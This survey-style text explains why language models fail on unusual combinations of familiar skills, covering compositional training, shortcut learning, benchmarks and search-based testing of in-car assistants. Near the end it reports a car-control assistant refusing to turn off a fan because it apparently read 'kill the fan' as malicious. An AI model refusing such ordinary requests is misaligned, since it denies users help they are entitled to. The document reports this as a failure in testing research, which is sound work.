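Short tasks that train one skill at a time are easier to write and check, but the evidence suggests that they don't teach models to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, leaving out any problem that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills, but in almost all cases they still failed on problems that combined them.

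He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared a model trained on single operations with one trained on sequences of operations. Both had the same number of training steps. The operations act on data structures, which are ways for a program to organise information, such as a list or a sorted tree. A single operation might be inserting a number at a given place in a list. The training problems were of size 5–10, and the test problems went up to size 30.

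Training on sequences of operations improved accuracy on sequences and maintained or improved it on single operations. Training on single operations helped only marginally on tests that repeated one operation many times, and hardly at all on tests that alternated insertions and deletions. It helped least on tasks that split into branches and later merge the results. The model trained this way was almost perfect at the operations themselves, but its accuracy on these branching tasks soon fell to near zero as the problems grew. Even the model trained on composed tasks did much worse on longer versions of the branching tasks.

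Their explanation is partly mathematical. Let ε be the error rate on single operations. Let q(c) be how often situation c occurs in single-operation training, and μₜ(c) how often it occurs at step t of a composed task that has gone well so far. The chance of failing a task of T steps is then at most

C × ε, where C is the largest value of Σₜ μₜ(c) / q(c) over all situations c.

If training contains each situation in the same proportion as the composed tasks do, C equals T, so with 20 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, at most 2% of tasks fail. If one situation is ten times rarer in training than in the composed tasks, C rises to 200 and the maximum failure rate rises to 20%. This is a worst case, but it shows how a model can do very well on the parts on average and still do poorly on the whole, since its few errors may all fall in the situations that composed tasks produce. Branching tasks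 can also present several possible next operations at once, which single-operation training never does, so even perfect accuracy on the parts does not guarantee any success on the whole task.

Practice on composed tasks also covers their parts. If a mistake in the first step ruins the whole task, a model that rarely fails the whole task must rarely fail the first step.

Researchers disagree on how much a model needs to know about combining skills before reinforcement learning starts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve chains of arithmetic problems, each using the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked well if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without the chains of two, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model knew every separate skill. *Select and Improve* describes this finding as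 in tension with the work of Yuan and colleagues, who used no composed examples in their first stage of training.

The most likely explanation is the starting point. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so the model must sometimes succeed for it to work. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on pairs, which it could already solve some of the time. A model that starts with chains of three to five and always fails has nothing to learn from. If so, reinforcement learning extends a weak ability to combine more than it creates one, and a model may first need examples of any combination it never gets right.

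The method also works on less artificial problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. It compared models trained on these pairs with models that had reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. On chains of three problems, longer than any in training, training on pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.3% to 69.4% and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58.5% to 78.4%. The models trained on pairs also did better on standard mathematics tests.

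### Whether scale alone is enough

Chang and colleagues found that larger models needed no less data to learn which fragments are interchangeable. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, got a more hopeful result from a different kind of task. Their tasks are built from a set of M modules, each a grid of numbers. Each task uses a weighted sum of up to K modules to define a small network. The learner gets a description of the task and an input, and must predict the small network's output. The number of possible tasks grows roughly as M to the power K, so as M and K increase, there are soon too many tasks for any training set to include them all.

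Redhardt and colleagues trained standard networks on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest. The number of training tasks needed for near-perfect predictions grew much more slowly than the total number of tasks. Given enough data, larger networks also did consistently better on new combinations, even though they have more room to memorise. Results were similar whether the task description named the modules in words or only gave examples of the task.

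They proved that a network can represent every task in such a family with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to M, while memorising the tasks takes a number that grows exponentially. As the family expands, combining modules therefore requires far fewer neurons than memorising. The proof does not guarantee that training will find the solution that combines modules, but in these experiments training usually did.

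The two results are compatible. Chang and colleagues used random tables, which contain no rule simpler than the table itself, so a larger model had nothing more to learn. In the later experiments, the modules always combine by addition. Scale seems to help when the parts combine in a regular way, as the parts of many ordinary requests probably do. The limerick, the Portuguese and the crop insurance in the earlier example interfere very little with one another.

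The training data must still include every module, and no group of modules may appear only with its own members, because the data would then fit several different versions of the modules equally well. Performance dropped noticeably when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common, which suggests that a combination is safest when each of its parts is well represented. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports that, in controlled tests of vision models, generalisation to new combinations was driven by the diversity of the data rather than its quantity. More text with the same pairings may therefore do little for rare ones. Redhardt and colleagues themselves note that large models in practice often have a gap that scale does not close.

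### New maps and longer routes

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separated two things that tests of combining often mix. Its models found the shortest path on a map. This is a natural test of combining because every stretch of a shortest path is itself a shortest path, so a model that can plan short paths can plan each part of a long one.

The models did well on maps absent from training but consistently failed on routes longer than those in training. Tong and colleagues attribute these failures to instability when the model applies its procedure repeatedly. The amount and variety of training data limited what the models could do, and reinforcement learning made training more stable but did not change that limit. Extra computation when answering improved scores but did not fix the failures on longer routes.

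A new map with routes of ordinary length is close to a rare combination because it rearranges familiar elements, whereas a longer route introduces a new length. The success on new maps is therefore more relevant to rare combinations than the failure on long routes, although many real requests are unusual in both ways.

The studies of reinforcement learning fit this pattern better than they first appear to. Yuan and colleagues' model handled more functions than it had practised on, but its accuracy fell from 64% on two functions to about 15% on four. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each solution to the number puzzle Countdown as a tree of smaller calculations. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalised to larger puzzles and to tree shapes that had not occurred in training. They mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep,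 lopsided ones, and remained weak on trees with most of the calculations on the right, even when depth was equal. The arrangement of the parts can therefore matter as well as their number.

### The effect of written steps

Most of the gains from reinforcement learning come from models that write out their reasoning before they answer, known as chain of thought. Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025 that this reasoning is a "mirage". They trained small language models from scratch to transform letters in written steps. The steps were reliable on problems like those in training but went wrong when the transformations, the length or the format changed. If written steps are just another pattern a model has learned to reproduce, they cannot enable it to go beyond its training.

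One reply is that Zhao and colleagues' models learned by predicting text, a form of imitation, and imitation has done badly elsewhere too. In a study by He and colleagues, one model learned by copying perfect step-by-step solutions and another learned the same kind of task by reinforcement learning. The copying model did well on problems of familiar sizes, but its performance fell sharply on larger ones, where the reinforcement-learning model did better. Together with Yuan and colleagues' comparison on strings, this suggests that part of the brittleness comes from imitation and that better training can reduce it.

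Another reply is that writing out the steps can turn an unfamiliar problem into a series of familiar ones, as it did for the models that Pruthi and colleagues trained. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* likewise attributes the gains from reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks to new arrangements of familiar steps. Writing out steps helps in this way only if each step is familiar.

These replies answer the claim that written reasoning never goes beyond its training, but they concede much of the rest of the criticism. In tests by He and colleagues, practice on composed tasks brought only modest gains on tasks that needed skills missing from training, such as working in several dimensions. Writing out the reasoning also creates a difficulty, because a model reads everything it has written before it writes the next step. In a long solution, even an ordinary step therefore follows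 a text unlike any in training.

### Breaking a task into familiar calls

A harness can remove some of this difficulty. It is the program around a model that controls what text goes into each call to the model and which tools the model can use. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness called the Recursive Language Model, which keeps a long document outside the model's prompt. The main model receives the question and writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call of the model, and collects the answers.

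Suppose a user wants to know which kind of question is most common in a file of many thousands. The main model can write a loop that sends each batch of questions to a separate model call for labelling, then count the labels in code. The same loop works on a file eight times as long, because each call still gets only a short batch and the main model never has to read the file. Zhang and colleagues describe such a task as locally in-distribution, meaning that each call gets an input the model can already handle, even if the whole task is new.

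They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the longest test, documents had 2–4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 32,000–64,000 in training. With the harness, scores on the long versions closely followed training scores. Without it, the model often did better in training but improved less on the long versions. Some learned strategies also transferred to new domains, for example from searching for texts with a similar writing style to searching for similar mathematics problems.

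Results depended on the type of harness. A harness that keeps adding to a single record, but can store documents in files and call helper models, did well on tasks that a short program could solve. It did badly on tasks that required many separate judgements, because it had learned methods that work only on short documents, such as writing out long lists by hand.

Zhang and colleagues then turned to eight harder sets of tasks with long documents.

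| Average score on eight benchmarks | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole input in one prompt | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive harness | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Same, plus reinforcement learning on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Same harness, plus reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| Same harness, plus imitation of synthetic solutions (RLM-27B) | not tested | 58.5 |

The harness alone made the weaker model worse, since a model can't benefit from dividing up a task until it has learned how. Reinforcement learning on the short tasks added only 2.4 points for the stronger model, even though such training had carried over well to longer versions of the same tasks.

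The best-performing model, RLM-27B, scored 12.4 points higher than the stronger model with the harness alone, a relative gain of 26.9%. Zhang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples from each benchmark and find a way of dividing up the work. Claude then built artificial tasks with different content that the same approach would solve, and Qwen learned from worked solutions to them. The gain is good evidence that a model can learn a way of dividing up a task and use it on new material. It is weaker evidence about tasks no one has anticipated, because the strategies were chosen with these eight benchmarks in mind. The improvement also varied by benchmark, with one score rising from 51.4 to 82.0 and another from 64.8 to 64.9.

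Another of their experiments measures something close to a composition gap. They picked 87 tasks on which RLM-27B succeeded 97.5% of the time and chained them in groups of four, with each correct answer unlocking the next task. If the successes were independent, the model should have finished about 90% of the chains. It finished 55.2%. A hint to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness lowered this to 47.2%, but training on examples of doing so raised it to 77.5%. So a model using the harness still has to learn how to combine tasks, but it must learn to divide up the work rather than to handle a long and strange input, and training improved that skill too.

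### ARC-AGI-2 and the pace of change

Many of the models in these studies are small or old, and the best models have improved quickly. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. The near-zero scores in *Compositional-ARC* come from models of the earlier period, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

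A high score on such a test doesn't show how a model handles rare combinations in general. Minitron solved 95.71% of Mondorf and colleagues' puzzles when the examples showed the full combination but 0.70% when they showed only its parts, even though the transformations were the same. Success on one version of a puzzle can therefore be poor evidence of success on another, and grid puzzles differ even more from a request that combines an unusual language, format and subject.

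Test size is a further limit. A model that fails on 2.5% of puzzles of some kind has about a 5% chance of getting 120 of them all right, so even a perfect score on a test of that length wouldn't rule out such a failure rate. The failures may also be concentrated in a few combinations, each so rare that a test of ordinary size would almost certainly miss it. A model could fail on such a combination every time with no visible effect on its average score.

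## The view that failures come from shortcuts in correlated data

According to the third view, models fail on rare combinations because they learn shortcuts. If one feature nearly always accompanies the right answer in training, a rule that uses only that feature is easier to learn than one that uses both, and almost as accurate. A model may therefore be able to combine two features but still fail when the shortcut gives the wrong answer, because training never required it to use both. The other two views instead attribute failures to a lack of examples or practice.

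Suppose a task has two possible answers and a cue matches the right one in 95% of training cases. A model that uses only the cue scores 95% on a test with the same mix of cases, but 0% on the cases where the cue points to the wrong answer. A model that understood the task but made careless mistakes on one case in twenty would also score 95%, so the overall score doesn't distinguish the two. Training does little to correct the cue-only model, since learning the real rule would raise its score by at most five points. If the cue is wrong in half of users' requests, that model's accuracy drops to 50%.

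Cases that break the pairing are typically rare combinations. Cows and beaches are both common in photographs, but cows on beaches are not.

### Cues in pictures and sentence pairs

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates shortcuts with a simple network that sorted pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the shape.

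At least three rules fit those training pictures. The network could use shape, location or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures shows which rule the designer intended. Which rule the network learns depends partly on its design. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have used location in this way.

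Real data also contain shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe image networks that failed to recognise cows away from grass, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there. A larger dataset doesn't necessarily remove the link between grass and cows, because cows spend most of their time on grass.

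The best-known example in language comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). McCoy and colleagues studied models that read two sentences and judge whether the first implies the second. The models were trained on MNLI, which contains 392,702 such pairs written by crowd workers. The researchers suspected that the models had learned to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence was made from words in the first. They also considered two narrower versions of this rule, and counted the training pairs that fitted and contradicted each one.

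| The second sentence is | Example where the rule fails | Pairs that fit | Pairs that contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made only of words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| An unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| A complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

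The two narrower rules are right about 95% of the time, as in the example above, and the broadest about 89%. In 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict the broadest rule, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". These pairs give a model little reason to abandon the rule, because it could handle them with another shortcut that treats any such pair as a contradiction.

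McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test with 30,000 sentence pairs in which the rules are right half the time. All four models they tested answered "yes" to nearly everything. The models were almost perfect where the rules were right, but where the rules were wrong they mostly scored below 10%, much worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Crowd workers scored 75% and 77% on the two halves, so they found the test fairly hard but showed no such bias.

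One of the models was BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text. Earlier research had found that BERT is good at predicting whether a verb should be singular or plural, which requires some ability to tell a sentence's subject from its object. Yet it scored 0% on pairs that swapped the two, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge but had not learned from MNLI how to use it here. This is the central claim of the shortcut view, though the evidence is indirect because verb agreement is a different task.

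Word overlap still affects some more recent results. *JustLogic* (2025) tests deductive reasoning by having a model read a paragraph and decide whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. A rule that checks only whether the statement's wording appears in the paragraph gets 71.8% of the answers right. The test has since been extended to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose lead over Llama 3 70B grows from 24.2 to 34.1 points on questions where this cue can't help, so the cue had mainly inflated the scores of weaker models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to do worse on pairs of sentences with less wording in common, but this is only a correlation, and such pairs may simply be harder.

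### Waterbirds and the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) controlled the strength of the cue in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The network had to tell the two kinds of bird apart. The 4,795 training pictures included only 56 waterbirds on land.

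After full training, the network scored 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on its worst group. It must have used the bird as well as the background, because a network that used only the background would have scored 0% on that group. But after a single pass through the data, an otherwise similar network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group. These scores are close to the 95% and 0% expected from a network that uses only the background, which suggests that the network learned the background cue first.

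By the end of training, the network classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It had therefore partly memorised these exceptions without fully learning the rule they illustrate.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss measures how wrong each answer is. Sagawa and colleagues instead divided the examples into groups by the right answer and the cue, which gives four groups for the birds, and minimised the average loss of whichever group was doing worst:

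θ* = argmin_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the network's internal numbers, n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and ℓ is the loss on an example with input xᵢ and right answer yᵢ. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a network that uses only the background has an average loss of 0.05 and a worst-group loss of 1. A network that gets 10% of each group wrong has a loss of 0.10 on both measures. Ordinary training therefore favors the first network, while worst-group training favors the second.

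The new objective was not enough by itself. A large network can get every training example right, so even its worst group has almost no training loss left to reduce. When networks were trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare, accuracy on the worst group was 41.1% with both ordinary and worst-group training. Worst-group training became much more effective when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early or penalised large weights, both of which keep a network from fitting the training data perfectly.

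### Sentence templates and subject areas

The models in these studies sort inputs into a few categories, and one cue can be enough for that. A language model has to predict every word of a text, so a single cue should be less useful to it. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models still learn to associate a subject area with a sentence's grammatical form.

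They call this form a syntactic template, a frequent sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. A template can act as a shortcut when it is much more frequent in one subject area than in the data as a whole:

P(template | area) ≫ P(template)

If 17 equally common areas each had their own template, the first probability would be 17 times the second.

Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2, a family of open models, on 21,606 statements that link two names, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. Each kind of link had its own template with neutral wording. For example, a statement about a place and its country only called the two "associated". The model had to supply the second name.

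They then reworded the statements. "Exact" is the training wording, and the synonym, antonym and nonsense versions change its words but keep its grammar. A paraphrase has the same meaning with different grammar. The last column uses a template from another area, such as a statement about a place in the sentence form the model had learned for genres.

| Version | Example for a place and its country | Same area | Other area |
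|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Nonsense | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | "a fundamental association exists between" | 0.84 | 0.50 |

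With the exact wording, OLMo 2 13B Instruct's accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the template came from another area, although the model knew the facts and the sentence still made sense. Accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 for the 1-billion-parameter version and from 0.92 to 0.51 for the 7-billion-parameter version, so greater size did not solve the problem. Size did help with paraphrases in the same area, where accuracy rose from 0.53 for the smallest model to 0.84 for the largest.

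Shaib and colleagues concluded that grammatical form can override meaning, since replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference within an area. The antonym example in the table is weak evidence for this, because "lack" and "detachment" cancel out and leave the meaning close to the original. The right answer is also unclear when a sentence denies a link between two names. The template is not enough by itself, since the model completed only 13% of the nonsense sentences correctly even though they have the same grammar.

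The fall from 0.94 to 0.40 is also hard to interpret. Each area had only one template in training, and because the wording was neutral, the model could use the template to infer which kind of link to complete. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model had to name something associated with Catalonia, in a template that had been used in training to state what kind of thing something is. Its answer, roughly "province", counted as wrong because the expected answer was "Spain", but "province" is reasonable if the model inferred the link from the template. The experiment shows that models learn a perfect correlation between form and subject when their data contain one, but it can't show how strong such correlations are in ordinary text.

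To test whether the effect occurs outside this artificial setting, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, a public collection of training tasks with fixed templates that OLMo 2 7B had trained on. When the model judged the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy on instructions reworded with synonyms was 0.85 in the same area and 0.48 in other areas. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.36.

Nobody could reconstruct exactly which inputs had occurred with which templates, so Shaib and colleagues counted a template as belonging to an input's area if the model answered correctly with it, and as "foreign" otherwise. This weakens the comparisons, because a model that is sensitive to wording for any reason would tend to do worse on rewordings of the foreign templates.

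On the tweets, Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 in both conditions with synonyms, fell from 0.67 to 0.22 with antonyms, and improved from 0.50 to 0.67 with paraphrases. On a task like McCoy and colleagues' sentence pairs, its accuracy hardly changed. Shaib and colleagues took this as a sign that it had memorised particular inputs and answers rather than learned a link between template and area. They did not know whether GPT-4o or Llama-4-Maverick had trained on FlanV2, and they did not test reasoning models.

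### Altered riddles

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on questions that look like riddles but have plain answers. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. One riddle asks what has branches but no fruit, trunk or leaves, and one answer is a bank. The altered version asks what has branches, fruit, a trunk and leaves, and the answer is a tree.

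Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

| Correct answers (%) | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |

The models did well where people did badly, and the reverse. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% came from treating the riddle as a trick question. People's errors on genuine riddles were less one-sided, with 57.6% coming from too literal a reading.

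Memory seems to explain part of the difference. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to complete the rest word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely to solve the altered version. However, Gemini still solved 86% of the altered riddles, so memorizing a riddle does not force a model to give the familiar answer.

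Looking for a trick could be defended as sensible, because nearly all questions phrased like riddles contain one, and asking "How is this possible?" about an ordinary event implies that something is odd. Fascendini and colleagues reply that even if this is a reasonable guess, the models still failed to check whether the question needed a trick. People who read the same misleading wording looked for a trick in only 11.6% of their answers to altered riddles.

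The altered riddles are more convincing evidence of a shortcut than the neutral templates, because most of them have a clear answer that can be worked out from the question alone. The test still lacked a version that asked the same thing in plain words, which would have shown more directly that the riddle form caused the errors. Fascendini and colleagues also collected all the answers without extended reasoning, which might have given the models a chance to notice there was no trick.

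### Remedies and how well they work

If a shortcut comes from a correlation in the data, adding examples that break the correlation should weaken it. McCoy and colleagues retrained their models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS, about 8% as many as in the original training set. Most of the models then did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions went from 84.1% to 84.4%.

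The models might have just memorised the new sentence types, so McCoy and colleagues also left some types out of training. BERT did well on some of the omitted types. For example, it learned to treat sentences that begin with "certainly" differently from those that begin with "probably". On a separate test with different vocabulary and grammar, it improved greatly on short comparisons but only modestly on long ones.

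The extra data seem to have created a new shortcut on one omitted type, passive sentences where the right answer was "yes". BERT scored 0% on these, probably because the passive sentences in the new data were all examples of "no". Adding varied data therefore works best if the additions don't contain a strong correlation of their own.

Reweighting needs no new examples. Sagawa and colleagues compared three methods: ordinary training, training that shows the network each group equally often, and worst-group training. Each cell gives average accuracy, then accuracy on the worst group.

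| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Equal weight | Worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| Blond hair | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

On both sets of pictures, reweighting greatly improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered average accuracy by about two points. On the sentence pairs, where the cue was a negation word such as "never", reweighting slightly lowered accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it gave the rare group too much weight and the others too little. Worst-group training helped in all three cases, though least on the sentence pairs.

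These methods require someone to name the cue in advance, but the description can be imprecise. In the hair task, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the person's sex with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they named the right cue and 37.8% with ordinary training.

*UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches for the cues automatically. On HANS pairs where word overlap points to the wrong answer, it raised BERT's accuracy from 9.5% to 54.3%, while simpler search methods reached about 40%. The score varied widely between training runs, and 54.3% is close to chance. So the method removed much of BERT's bias towards "yes" but did not train it to judge these pairs reliably.

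Most of these remedies come from work on small models with one narrow task, and nobody can list all the cues in a general-purpose model's training data. Cues that trigger refusals are just as hard to list. Fascendini and colleagues leave open whether training on altered riddles would stop models from looking for tricks, and whether any improvement would extend beyond riddles.

### How to tell a shortcut from missing coverage

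A failure on a rare combination by itself fits both this view and the pattern-matching view, but the two predict different errors. A model that relies on a shortcut should give the answer associated with its cue, whereas a lack of evidence about the combination gives no reason to expect one wrong answer over another. Scores far below chance on HANS and answers that treat altered riddles as trick questions both fit the shortcut view better.

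The shortcut view also predicts that models should have little trouble with a rare combination when the cue happens to point to the right answer, as word overlap did in half of HANS. If the cue is misleading, the same model should answer correctly once someone removes it and leaves the rest of the request unchanged. On the pattern-matching view, removing the cue should help only if the new request is closer to combinations in the training data.

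More data of the same kind should also affect a pattern matcher and a model with a shortcut differently. Doubling a dataset doubles the number of cows on beaches but leaves their share unchanged. A pattern matcher should improve because it gets more shared contexts, but a shortcut would be as accurate as before, so training would not push a model any harder to drop it. In practice the number of exceptions probably matters too, because Sagawa and colleagues found that networks generalised less well from small groups than from large ones.

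Reweighting is a more direct test because it adds no new combinations. On the bird pictures, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% with equal weighting and to 91.4% with worst-group training. The data and the network's pretraining on other pictures therefore already provided most of what it needed, so a shortage of combinations can't have been the main cause of that failure.

This test is impossible when the correlation is perfect, because there are no exceptions to give more weight to. If every training picture of a cow shows grass, the data fit "cow" and "grass" equally well as meanings of the label. "Missing coverage" and "shortcut" then describe the same gap in the data, which only new examples or a built-in preference for the right rule can close.

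## How often unusual but valid requests break a model

A measured failure rate depends as much on the requests tested as on the model. For rare combinations, researchers would ideally test a random sample of the valid but unusual requests people make, and check that the model can handle each part by itself. They have mostly chosen or generated their test requests in other ways, so their rates can be far higher or lower than the rate such a sample would give.

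### How many unusual combinations make sense

Mixing familiar parts at random produces a lot of nonsense, and a model's failure on nonsense doesn't count. *Language use is only sparsely compositional* (Sathe, Fedorenko and Zaslavsky, 2024) studied how much nonsense this produces for English adjective-noun phrases. A large corpus of American English had about 25 million such phrases, 4.4 million of them distinct. When Sathe and colleagues drew 25 million pairs at random, keeping each word as frequent as before, they got 8.9 million distinct pairs.

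They measured variety by entropy, H, which is higher when there are more possible outcomes and they are more evenly spread. For adjectives A and nouns N,

H(A,N) = H(A) + H(N) − I(A;N)

The first two terms depend only on how often each word occurs. The last term, mutual information, measures how much knowing the adjective helps in guessing the noun. It is zero when adjectives and nouns are paired at random and rises as the pairings become more selective. Even among the 1,000 most frequent adjectives and the 1,000 most frequent nouns, only about 300,000 of the million possible pairs occurred in the corpus.

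Sathe and colleagues then asked 1,000 fluent English speakers how much sense such pairs make, using 10,000 that were largely absent from the corpus. Most pairs got low ratings, but many got high ones, and people agreed closely on the ratings. Valid combinations therefore seem to be a minority of the unused ones, but a large one.

Neither the language models' probabilities nor the frequencies of the separate words explained more than a tenth of the variation in these ratings. This is only weak evidence that the models misunderstood the phrases, because a phrase can be unlikely and still make sense. The models were also much weaker than today's.

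### Covering arrays

Software testers have long faced more combinations of feature values than they can test. Combinatorial testing covers every small group of values instead. In a test set with two-way (or pairwise) coverage, every pair of values from different features appears together in at least one test. With t-way coverage, every group of t values from different features does. A covering array is a list of tests with t-way coverage.

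Suppose requests vary in language, form and length, with two values each. That gives eight full combinations and 12 pairs of values. Four tests cover all 12 pairs:

| Test | Language | Form | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Letter | Short |
| 2 | English | Poem | Long |
| 3 | Portuguese | Letter | Long |
| 4 | Portuguese | Poem | Short |

A model that always fails on Portuguese poems will fail test 4. The tester then needs further tests to find the cause, because test 4 is also the only test of short Portuguese texts and of short poems. A model that fails only on long Portuguese poems will pass all four tests.

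*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. These make 36 combinations, two of which break a rule about which options work together. Nine tests can cover every valid pair of options in the other 34. Nine is the minimum because the operating systems and browsers alone form nine pairs, and each test covers only one of them.

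The method relies on the assumption that interactions among only a few factors cause most faults. Qin and colleagues cite analyses of fault reports from several software projects, in which two-way testing could detect over 70% of faults and three-way testing about 90%. In a similar study, six-way testing could detect nearly all faults.

This evidence comes from conventional programs, where a fault may be in code that runs only under one or two conditions and usually causes the same error whenever those conditions hold. A language model may fail on a combination only occasionally, or only with certain wording, so passing one test for each pair of features is much weaker evidence that the pair is safe.

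### Navigation requests in a BMW

Researchers at BMW and the Technical University of Munich tested requests with many more features. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, studied assistants that recommend places to a driver. Their requests varied in 13 features:

- six of content (type of venue, cuisine, price, rating, parking and payment)
- four of style (politeness, slang, how indirect the request is, and how far the driver addresses the assistant like a person)
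- three of disturbance (missing words, fillers such as "hm", and words replaced by others that sound alike)

Together they allow 11,664,000 combinations. At five seconds per test, trying them all would take about 675 days.

Sorokin and colleagues instead used an evolutionary search, which works in four steps:

1. Pick 20 random combinations and remove clashes, such as a choice of cuisine at a car repair shop.
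2. Have GPT-4o mini turn each combination into a request of at most 12 words.
3. Send the requests to the assistant and score its answers.
4. Favour the requests with the worst answers, swap feature values between them, change a few other values at random, and repeat for three hours.

Each answer gets two scores. One compares the recommended place with what the driver asked for. The other rates the wording of the answer, with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

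score = 0.55 × relevance + 0.30 × directness + 0.15 × follow-up

An answer fails if either score is below 0.75. This definition of failure is broad, because a fully relevant answer with a good follow-up question would still fail, with a score of 0.70, if it was too long-winded to get any marks for directness.

With this search, the test failure rate ranged from 24% for GPT-5-Chat to 39% for Mistral 7B. Sorokin and colleagues left out several other small models because more than 90% of their answers failed in preliminary runs.

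Some failures in BMW's own assistant clearly came from an odd mixture of features. In one, the German word "Schau" replaced the similar-sounding "show", so the request became "Schau me please a bar". The assistant treated the request as German and replied in German that it had found nothing. Another type of failure had little to do with language, since the call to the assistant's software failed. An expert with seven years' experience of testing such systems considered all nine types of failure realistic and said that earlier testing had not found two of them.

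*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) later found similar problems in a car-control assistant that used GPT-5. The assistant's most common failure was leaving out part of a request. In another case, a user asked it to turn off a reading light, shut down the climate control and "kill the fan". It refused, probably because it interpreted the slang as malicious.

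### Why these ratios are not base rates

The search was designed to find failures, and its failure rate was on average about 2.5 times that of the baselines, random sampling and a method based on four-way coverage. Dividing each model's failure rate under the search by 2.5 suggests that, without the search, about 10% of requests would have failed for GPT-5-Chat and about 16% for Mistral 7B. These estimates are rough because the search's advantage varied between models.

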